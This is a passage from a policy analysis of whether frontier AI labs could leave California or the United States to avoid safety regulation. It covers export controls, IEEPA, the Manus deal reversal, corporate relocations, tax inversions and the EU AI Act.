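Almost none of these ties would stop a lab from moving to another state. Amazon and Microsoft are based in Washington State and Oracle in Texas, and Google would serve a customer in Austin as readily as one in San Francisco. Much of the compute is already outside California. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana held chips for Anthropic equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic could also keep its Nasdaq listing and Delaware incorporation if it moved to Texas.

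For a move within the United States, *C* and *K* are therefore close to zero, and a lab would mainly face disruption and the loss of researchers who refused to go. OpenAI is also bound by a promise it made to California's attorney general during its 2025 restructuring to stay in the state. Considering only suppliers and investors, a threat to leave California over a state safety law is more believable than a threat to leave the country. But moving to Texas would not free a lab from a federal rule, or from a state rule covering any model offered in California.

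## Whether governments can stop a lab from leaving

Suppliers and investors can make leaving expensive, but only a government can forbid it. Redwood Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, argued in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the US government could forbid a lab to leave, and would. The essay considers a lab that might want to leave because of strict federal safety rules or because officials had turned against it.

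To leave completely, a lab would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights abroad. Redwood argues that the president could stop most of this without asking Congress. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover AI chips, and shipping a chip abroad counts as an export even if the owner keeps it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Any move would involve some foreign transactions, such as renting an office, so the government could freeze the money. People who break either law can go to prison.

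Redwood also thinks a lab could not leave in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier lab would need to move millions out of data centres that officials can easily watch. The lab could instead abandon its chips and weights and start again abroad, but it would fall behind its rivals, and the US government could press chipmakers and international banks not to serve it. Redwood concludes that labs probably cannot leave, and therefore cannot use the threat of leaving to bargain against regulation.

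These powers are as broad as Redwood says, and the president could use them, but few rules already in force apply to a move to an allied country.

### Where chips can go without a licence

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, but the government never enforced it. Exporters still need licences for China and other countries of concern. The agency added five countries where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

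| Where the lab wants its chips | If its head office is in the US | If its head office has moved there |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France or Canada | No licence | No licence |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No licence, but the exporter must report | Licence |
| China | Licence | Licence |

A lab could therefore send chips to Britain today without asking permission. The president could change that quickly, since the new rule already lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five after consulting another senior official. If Britain joined the list on the same terms, American labs could still build there, but a lab that had moved its head office to London would need a licence for new chips. That gives a lab a good reason to keep its head office in the United States, wherever it builds.

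The rule also makes it harder for Chinese labs to train elsewhere. Until November they could generally rent American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips in a data centre now need a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier training cluster. An American lab that moved to China would face the same limit.

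### Model weights and the order against Anthropic

No current rule forbids taking model weights abroad, although Redwood's essay treats it as illegal. The AI Diffusion Rule put some advanced weights on the list of controlled technologies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November rule removed weights from the list.

The government can still impose controls on a named model by sending its developer a letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or to release them to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic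 could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored global access to Fable (Bove, 2026).

Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. The department had never treated online access to a model as an export, and in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code.

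These objections would not help a departing lab much, because it would be sending the weights themselves. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law. An order against copying weights to London would have a firmer basis than the order against Anthropic's customers, although officials would still have to explain the danger. One of the regulations they cited in June concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which would be an odd reason to keep a model out of Britain.

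The June order also showed how quickly one department can act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). But a letter works best before the weights have left the country. Cloud companies already serve American models from data centres in Europe and Asia, so copies of many weights are probably abroad now. American export law can apply to those copies, but it would be harder to enforce if the lab's leaders had left too.

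### Freezing the money

IEEPA gives the president more power over a lab's money than over its weights. The act's section *Presidential authorities* covers foreign exchange, bank transfers in which a foreigner has an interest, and the export of currency and securities. A lab could not easily pay salaries in London if American banks refused to send the money.

The Supreme Court narrowed the act in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc., et al. v. Trump*. Six of the nine justices held that the act does not let a president impose tariffs, because a tariff is a tax and the power to tax belongs to Congress. The ruling does little to help a lab leave. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the act expressly allows a president to "prevent or prohibit" exports, and that the Court cited the act's list of powers to show that tariffs were missing from it. Redwood also considers the ruling irrelevant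 to an outright ban.

The case is a better guide to how long a legal challenge can take. Trump began imposing the tariffs in early 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A lab that waited a year for a court to release its bank accounts could fall behind other frontier labs even if it won.

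IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" is a more serious problem for Redwood's argument. Congress has barred presidents from using the act to stop exports of information in any format, such as films, photographs and publications. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A lab could argue that weights are information too, and an Anthropic customer has made a similar argument about Fable in a lawsuit against the June order.

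It is hard to predict whether a court would put model weights, which can help someone write a cyberweapon, in the same category as films and photographs. The government could avoid the question by controlling the weights under export law and using IEEPA only for the money. The EAR exempt software that its owner has distributed widely, but a lab's secret weights would not qualify.

### People who leave and labs that expand slowly

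Neither law lets the government keep researchers in the country. The text of IEEPA published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, exempts ordinary travel transactions, including living expenses abroad. The government can revoke a passport on national security grounds, but it would have to do this one person at a time. The Supreme Court confirmed that power in 1981 in the case of a former CIA officer.

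The government has more power over what Americans do once they are abroad. In October 2022 it barred them from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. No similar rule covers working for an AI lab in Britain.

Redwood accepts that individuals could leave, but doubts that they could compete with their old labs using only what they remember. They probably couldn't at first, but with enough compute, people who trained one frontier model can train another. Anthropic's founders did so after leaving OpenAI, although they had the advantages of staying in San Francisco and raising American money.

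Slow expansion abroad is a bigger weakness in the argument. A lab can hire in London and put each new data centre abroad for years without appearing to leave. This is easier now that the US has repealed the Biden rule, which would have required companies to keep at least half their compute at home. At recent growth rates, a lab that put every new chip abroad would have most of its compute there within two years.

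Redwood expects even a gradual exit to provoke a backlash. But officials would first have to recognise that an expansion they had allowed was becoming an exit, and the longer they took, the less of the lab they could still keep in the country. They could still cut off its supply of new chips, which would badly hurt a growing lab wherever its existing chips were.

### How China reversed the sale of Manus

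Butterfly Effect is the closest real case of an AI company trying to leave. It began in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and in March 2025 launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). This was a real relocation, and there is no public sign that Beijing tried to stop it. But the company was much easier to move than a frontier lab because it built its agent on other companies' models and had no large stock of chips.

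In late December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January that it would examine the deal. In March the authorities barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April China's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it. By then the deal had been complete for four months, and Manus's investors had been paid.

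Undoing the sale took until the end of the summer. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders tried to raise $1 billion for a buyback (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). The Business Times reported in *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) that Tencent and other early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 11 August, Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the sale.

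By early September Manus was independent again under its founders and still based in Singapore. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that its final ownership was unresolved and that Tencent was under discussion as the largest shareholder.

Beijing had therefore reversed the sale but not the company's move abroad. The founders were in China and could not leave, which gave Beijing leverage over them that Washington would struggle to match. Meta also had reason to comply because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. The United States could put similar pressure on a foreign buyer that needed American customers or banks. The case is good evidence that a determined government can undo a deal after a company has gone abroad, but it does little to show that a government will notice or object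 while the company is leaving.

### China's limits on travel

Since the Manus sale, China has tightened control over AI specialists still in the country. Bloomberg reported that some leading researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have faced travel restrictions since early 2026. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips abroad. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

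Under published rules in force since 15 September, Chinese authorities can stop anyone thought to endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). People who break the rules on exporting technology can also lose the right to travel.

In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. The controls would apply when a company transferred a model abroad or ran it on foreign servers, but not when foreigners used it through a website or app (*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026)). If they were adopted, a Chinese lab that wanted to leave could need permission to move its weights as well as its leading researchers.

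Travel limits can also push people out. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. A policy that keeps today's senior researchers in China could therefore lead some younger ones to leave before they need permission to travel.

### When Washington would use its power

Redwood compares a frontier lab's departure to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. It expects huge press coverage and immediate action from the president. That seems right for a sudden move to China, and probably for one to the Gulf. The administration has allowed some chip sales to China, but those bring American companies revenue, which losing a lab would not.

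It is harder to predict how the US government would respond to a move to an ally. Redwood notes that it has threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and has used sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. In both cases it wanted help against an adversary, whereas blocking a move to London would mean treating Britain itself as the risk.

The fight over US Steel may be a closer comparison. President Biden blocked its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in January 2025 on national security grounds. Trump allowed the sale that June in return for a say in how US Steel is run. The US government might similarly let a lab move to Britain if it kept some control over the lab's models.

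A government might be glad to see a lab go, but officials who dislike a lab can still care a great deal about who gets its technology. The Trump administration labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later celebrated throwing the company out of the Pentagon. Yet in June the administration responded to its concerns about Anthropic by tightening its control over the company's models.

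Using the power has drawbacks for the government too. Rozenshtein thought a long ban on Fable could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and the government withdrew its order after eighteen days. Even so, a lab would have to take a small risk of a freeze seriously. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so eighteen days without revenue would cost it about $2.3 billion. A 5 percent chance of that is an expected loss of about $115 million, which is more than a year of savings in the earlier invented example.

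How much Redwood's conclusion about bargaining matters for safety rules depends on who makes the rule. A federal government that had just passed a strict safety law would have good reason to stop labs from escaping it, so a threat to leave the country should carry little weight. But export controls cannot stop a lab from moving from California to Texas, and an administration that opposed California's rules might welcome the move. A lab could also threaten to put its next thousand jobs in London, and no current American law would stop it from doing so.

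## Changes of incorporation and headquarters compared with moves of people and work

When technology companies announce that they are leaving California, most of their Californian staff usually stay. SpaceX, for instance, is incorporated and headquartered in Texas, but its AI business is in Palo Alto. In 2025, OpenAI was also reported to have discussed leaving the state. Such announcements and reports can refer to where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or where its people work, and different laws depend on each.

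### What incorporation and a headquarters address decide

An American company chooses one state to incorporate in, and it need not employ anyone there. That state's law governs disputes among the company's shareholders, directors and officers, such as whether the directors paid the chief executive too much. Courts elsewhere apply the same law. In *Ezrasons, Inc. v. Rudd* (2025), a shareholder sued the directors of Barclays, an English bank, in New York, and the state's highest court applied English law. Judge Cannataro wrote in the decision that few principles of corporate law are more firmly established than this one.

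A company's headquarters is where its top executives run it. People can generally sue a company over any kind of claim in the states where it is headquartered and incorporated, but in other states they can sue only over claims connected with what it did there. A lab that moved both its headquarters and its incorporation to Texas would therefore be somewhat harder to sue in California, though not over its work or sales in California.

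| Law | What it depends on | Does reincorporating change it? | Does a new headquarters address change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' rights and directors' duties | Place of incorporation | Yes | No |
| Employment law | Where each person works | No | Only for staff who move |
| Consumer protection | Where the customers are | No | No |
| California's tax on company profits | For most companies, where the customers are | No | Hardly |
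| State income tax on executives | Where they live and work | No | Only for executives who move |
| US export licences for advanced chips | Where the chips go and where the head office is | No | Yes, if the head office goes abroad |
| The EU's AI Act | Where companies sell a model or people use its output | No | No |

If a state's safety law covered only developers headquartered there, a lab could escape it by changing its headquarters address. Legislators can avoid this by applying the law to developers that sell or do their work in the state.

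### Tesla's two moves to Texas

Tesla changed its headquarters in 2021 and its state of incorporation in 2024. The headquarters move followed a quarrel between its chief executive, Elon Musk, and Californian officials, who had closed Tesla's Fremont factory during the pandemic. In December 2021 Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to a factory it was building near Austin. In *Tesla officially moves headquarters from California to Texas*, AP reported that about 10,000 of Tesla's 71,000 employees worldwide worked at the old headquarters, but it could not establish how many would move.

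Tesla kept a very large base in California. Tesla (2023) reported that its direct employment in the state grew to 47,000 during 2022, the first full year after the move. In February 2023 Musk and the state's governor toured a new "global engineering and AI headquarters" in Palo Alto, according to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom Welcomes New Tesla Global Engineering and AI HQ in California* (2023). Tesla expected 1,400 people to work there, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Sets Up California Base in Walk Back From Musk's Bashing* (2023). The part of Tesla most like an AI lab therefore had a Californian headquarters within 15 months of the move.

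Texas did gain a lot of jobs, mainly because Tesla built a factory there. EVMagz reports that the factory employed 21,191 people in 2024 and 16,506 in 2025. In September 2026 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than 30,000 people in Austin by 2028, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Plans to More Than Double Austin Headcount to 30,000 by 2028* (2026). His forecasts are often too optimistic, but Tesla's growth may well continue to shift towards Texas.

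On 30 January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla pay package, and the same day Musk asked his followers on X whether Tesla should reincorporate in Texas. The board had discussed the idea before, but the ruling seems to have been the main reason it acted. In its *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), Tesla asked shareholders to approve the change and promised that its headquarters, jobs, offices and number of employees would stay the same. The direct financial benefit it listed was a saving of $250,000 a year in Delaware franchise tax, a trivial sum for Tesla. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother cast 84 percent of their votes in favour, according to Sidley (2024), the law firm that advised the board's committee.

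The pay dispute stayed in Delaware after Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas. In December 2024, six months after the move, the same judge refused to reinstate the package on the basis of a second shareholder vote. She also awarded the opposing lawyers $345 million, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026) recounts. Delaware's supreme court restored the package a year later.

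Californian employment law still applied to Tesla's workers in California after both changes. In February 2022, two months after the headquarters moved, the state's civil rights agency sued Tesla for discriminating against Black workers at Fremont. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla goes to trial over racism claims against Black workers at 'plantation'*, reports that the case covers more than 6,000 people. The agency's pay comparison runs to June 2024, so it includes two and a half years when Tesla was headquartered in Texas. A judge has tentatively found against the company, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Could Owe Millions After Judge Tentatively Finds It Discriminated* (2026). A state safety rule about how researchers test models in a Californian office could likewise apply to a lab headquartered in Texas.

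### Oracle, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Coinbase

Oracle announced in December 2020 that it would move its headquarters from Redwood City, California, to Austin. Two years earlier, it had opened an Austin campus that could eventually hold 10,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oracle joins Silicon Valley exodus with Austin HQ move* (2020). By April 2024, Oracle had assigned about 2,500 employees to offices in Texas and 6,900 to offices in California, according to internal documents described by TechCentral. A local development group counted 4,200 Oracle employees in Austin alone, according to Axios' *What Oracle's HQ move means for Austin* (2024). That count may be higher because it included people who worked from home. About 37,000 of Oracle's American staff had no assigned office, so the full split between the two states is unknown.

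That month Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the company would move its headquarters again, to Nashville. Oracle had promised to create 8,500 jobs there by 2031, and it reportedly offered some employees tens of thousands of dollars to move. By January 2026 only about 800 people worked in its Nashville offices, after a net gain of seven in 2025, according to *Oracle struggles to attract workers to Nashville ‘world HQ’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Employees reportedly worried that Oracle's lower pay band for Nashville would limit their future salaries. Oracle's SEC filings still listed Austin as its address.

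Oracle's trouble getting staff to move to Nashville suggests that *P*, the productivity lost when staff refuse to move, could be large. A frontier lab could offer staff much more money to move than Oracle did, but nearby rivals could also offer them much more to stay in the area.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes servers, announced a move from San Jose to a suburb of Houston in the same month as Oracle. According to Mossdorf's *Strict Laws and Wealth Tax*, the company blamed Californian property prices and wanted a better base for recruiting. It already had more of its American staff in Houston than in any other city, largely because Hewlett-Packard had bought the Houston computer maker Compaq in 2002. The headquarters moved to where many employees already were, and the company kept an engineering campus in San Jose. A move would be much harder for an AI lab with most of its researchers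 in San Francisco.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved its legal incorporation from Delaware to Texas in December 2025. Its chief legal officer complained that Delaware's courts had become inconsistent. Texas law now governs the company's internal affairs, while its jobs, offices and contracts stay as they were, according to Coinbase's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025). Coinbase says it has no headquarters because its staff work remotely, and it lists a New York address only because the SEC asked for one. Spirkovski explains in *Coinbase Reincorporates in Texas Following Tesla’s Delaware Exit* that shareholder disputes now go to Texas courts. By September 2026, a Texas judge had scheduled a hearing in one such dispute, according to The Brown Law Firm's *Notice of Hearing on Motion to Seal Court Records* (2026).

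Moving headquarters may still affect where a company grows. The Bay Area Council Economic Institute's *Taking Stock of the Business Exodus* compared hiring before and after four companies moved their headquarters out of California. All four kept hiring in the state, but at three of them California's share of new jobs fell. The fourth, the broker Charles Schwab, had been hiring faster in Texas before it announced its move. Four companies are too few to show that moving headquarters caused the shift, and a company that expects to grow in Texas has good reason to put its headquarters there. But a lab's hiring could shift gradually in the same way.

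### How many jobs California loses

The best data on headquarters moves come from the Public Policy Institute of California, a nonpartisan research group. Its report *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025) uses records of all business establishments in the state. Between 2011 and 2021, California lost a net 1,250 headquarters, or 2.3 percent of the total. About 83,200 jobs went with them, or 3.6 percent of all headquarters jobs (roughly a third of one percent a year). The companies that left kept their other California branches and did not seem to cut jobs there any more than companies whose headquarters stayed.

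Companies that started or closed mattered much more than those that moved. Over the same period 23,800 headquarters opened in California and 16,500 closed.

Two findings support the concern about regulation. Headquarters that left California tended to go to states with lower taxes and lighter rules, and the net loss grew from about 10 in 2011 to more than 200 in 2021. Bohn and colleagues think that other states' tax cuts and deregulation may partly explain the increase, because California's own burden barely changed. But their data can't separate the effect of regulation from that of other attractions, such as cheaper housing.

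Ohanian and Vranich, writing for the Hoover Institution, are more pessimistic. They found 272 companies that moved their headquarters out of California between January 2018 and June 2021, including 74 in the first half of 2021, more than in all of 2020. Bohn and colleagues counted even more departures, over 400 in 2021 alone, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the departures matter. A report from Claremont McKenna College calls the idea of a mass business departure misleading and notes that famous relocations such as Tesla's and Oracle's have reinforced it.

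These studies are good evidence that a count of departing headquarters overstates how much work is leaving, even though none of them is about AI labs and most of the companies that left had fewer than 100 employees.

### Tax inversions and legal moves abroad

American companies have also moved their legal homes abroad. In a tax inversion, an American company became the subsidiary of a foreign parent, often in Bermuda or Ireland, and its shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in the parent. The executives could stay in the United States, because American tax law generally treated a company as foreign if it was incorporated in another country.

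Until 2018 the United States taxed its companies' worldwide profits at up to 35 percent, though they could usually delay the tax on foreign profits by leaving the money abroad. An inversion made it easier to keep future foreign profits out of this system. It could also reduce the tax on American profits. Suppose a parent in Bermuda lent its American subsidiary $1 billion at 6 percent interest. The subsidiary would deduct $60 million of interest a year from its taxable profit, which would save it

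$60 million × 35% = $21 million

and Bermuda would not tax the interest that the parent received.

Companies that changed their country of incorporation had to move very little else. Ingersoll-Rand, an industrial manufacturer based in New Jersey, became a Bermuda company at the end of 2001 and expected to save at least $40 million a year. Its executives stayed in New Jersey. Medtronic, a medical device company, became an Irish company in 2015 by buying Covidien, which was already Irish. It kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota and promised to add 1,000 jobs there.

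Congress passed the main law against inversions in 2004. If the American company's old shareholders ended up with at least 80 percent of the new parent, the United States would tax that parent as an American company. The law made an exception for companies with substantial business in the new country, which the Treasury defined in 2012 as at least a quarter of the group's staff, assets and income. A company could therefore still leave the American tax system by moving a fairly large part of its real business.

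Companies could also move their legal home abroad by merging with a foreign firm big enough to bring the old shareholders' stake in the combined company below 80 percent, as Medtronic did. In April 2016 the Treasury made it harder to get below that threshold by merging with foreign firms that had grown by buying American companies. Two days later Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, which was legally based in Ireland. The 2017 tax law cut the main corporate rate to 21 percent, which left companies with much less to gain from moving.

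Inversions are strong evidence that companies will change their legal nationality when a costly law depends on where they are incorporated. Governments can also be slow to respond, since the first inversion, to Panama, took place in the early 1980s. But a lab would gain little from an inversion if a safety rule depended on where it trained or sold its models.

### Proposition 40 and the founders who left

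Proposition 40, a California ballot measure, would have imposed a one-time tax, due in 2027, of 5 percent of the net worth of every billionaire who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Voters decided on it in November 2026, so anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding the tax had to leave ten months earlier.

Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, began moving away before the deadline, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The investor Peter Thiel moved his firm Thiel Capital to Miami. Mossdorf reports that Page and Brin also moved many of their private companies to Nevada and Florida, including those that managed their yachts and a stake in a private airport terminal.

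No frontier lab is known to have moved its operations after a founder left because of the tax. Google stayed in Mountain View, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still based in San Francisco when the state voted (Ma, 2026, *Voters in Silicon Valley rejected the billionaire wealth tax*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he would stay and pay whatever tax California imposed, because the talent was in Silicon Valley.

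The measure failed, with 52.9 percent of voters against it in the still-incomplete count on 9 November. The main opposing committee raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin (ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026)). Supporters have said they may try again in 2028, but Proposition 42, a separate measure that was leading in the count, would amend the state constitution to ban such taxes.

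Economists disagreed about how much money had already left. A Hoover Institution paper cited by Newsweek estimated that nearly 30 percent of the tax base had gone and that the tax would raise only about $30 billion. Another paper, co-written by one of the measure's drafters, estimated that it would raise $100 billion. Even if the Hoover figure is right, it measures the wealth of a few individuals and doesn't show how much research left.

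For a founder worth $100 billion, the tax would have been $5 billion. Even if the founder had thought it had only a one in five chance of passing, leaving would have saved an expected $1 billion. Leaving required a new home and some inconvenience. The company's researchers, chips and investors could stay where they were, so *P*, *C* and *K* in the inequality were close to zero.

If a safety rule covers models that a company trains or sells in California, it still applies after the founder moves to Miami. To avoid it, the lab would have to move the work or give up the sales. The founders' departures are therefore poor evidence that safety rules would drive labs away. The labs themselves stayed, but this does not show that they would tolerate a strict safety rule, because the tax did not fall on them.

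A tax on founders could still affect a lab indirectly. Musk moved to Texas in 2020, and Tesla's headquarters followed a year later. Opponents of Proposition 40 also feared that founders whose wealth was mostly in shares would have to sell their controlling stakes to pay the tax. To avoid this, Meta agreed to give Mark Zuckerberg non-voting shares that he could sell to cover the tax. In return, he promised to stay in California for eight years, barring "material unforeseen circumstances".

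## What AI companies did after the EU passed its rules

The EU's AI Act covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). Companies have been reacting to the Act since 2023, when it was still a draft. If safety rules drive labs away, there should be some sign of it in Europe.

### What the act requires

The act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. The developer must keep technical documentation for the model, give information about it to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish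 a summary of the training data.

Above 10^25 FLOP, the act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks, although it can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies. It must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. A data centre with a million of them, about the size of Abilene, running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach the threshold in

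10^25 ÷ (10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds

or about seven hours. Any new frontier model will therefore be far above it.

The AI Act still applies to foreign companies after the EU amended it in July 2026, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A lab that moved out of Paris but kept selling in France would therefore still have to comply.

The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the general-purpose AI rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 7 percent ceiling applies to practices that the act bans. Based on Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. A lab that earns more than 3 percent of its revenue in the EU would still lose more sales in a year by withdrawing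 than it would pay in one maximum fine.

The duties start in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban begins on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
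| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The last two dates and the new ban come from the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). According to the law's preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Companies that make hiring software gained more time, but frontier labs gained very little because the amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, 2026).

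Enforcement has been gentle so far. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*), though it can also order a company to withdraw a model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies have therefore mostly been responding to rules that nobody had yet enforced against them.

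### OpenAI's threat to leave

OpenAI's first serious dispute with a European regulator was about privacy. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT after a data breach, partly because OpenAI had not told users enough about how it used their data (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). OpenAI blocked Italian users and then negotiated. It published more about its training data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data, and added an age check (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after the ban.

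Less than a month later, Sam Altman criticised the draft AI Act in London, objecting that it might class models such as GPT-4 as "high risk". He said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023)). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023)).

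Altman was talking about withdrawing from the EU market, not about relocating, as many people remember it. OpenAI's researchers were in San Francisco. He also said that OpenAI would try to comply, so the remark was milder than the headlines suggested. The final act gave general-purpose models their own category instead of treating them all as high-risk, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to leave over the draft it disliked, and it is hard to know whether Altman was bluffing. The threat may have helped to change the draft, although he told Reuters at the time that he had already heard the EU would soften it.

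OpenAI made one legal change that helped it, setting up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, a week before the Italian ban. In February 2024 the Irish privacy regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company normally answers to the regulator of the member state where it has its main establishment. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million anyway in November 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case should have gone to Ireland, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains.

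Choosing Ireland was in effect regulatory arbitrage, whatever OpenAI's reasons, and it required no researchers to move. But it changed only who enforced the law. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules, and the Irish regulator can still pursue the case. A lab couldn't change who enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in the same way, because the Commission alone enforces them across the EU.

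### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet the act's duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature therefore shows that a lab plans to keep selling in Europe, but not that it likes the rules.

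The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among them.

Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the act (Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025)). Meta still had to comply with the act, but it would have to show its compliance in some other way.

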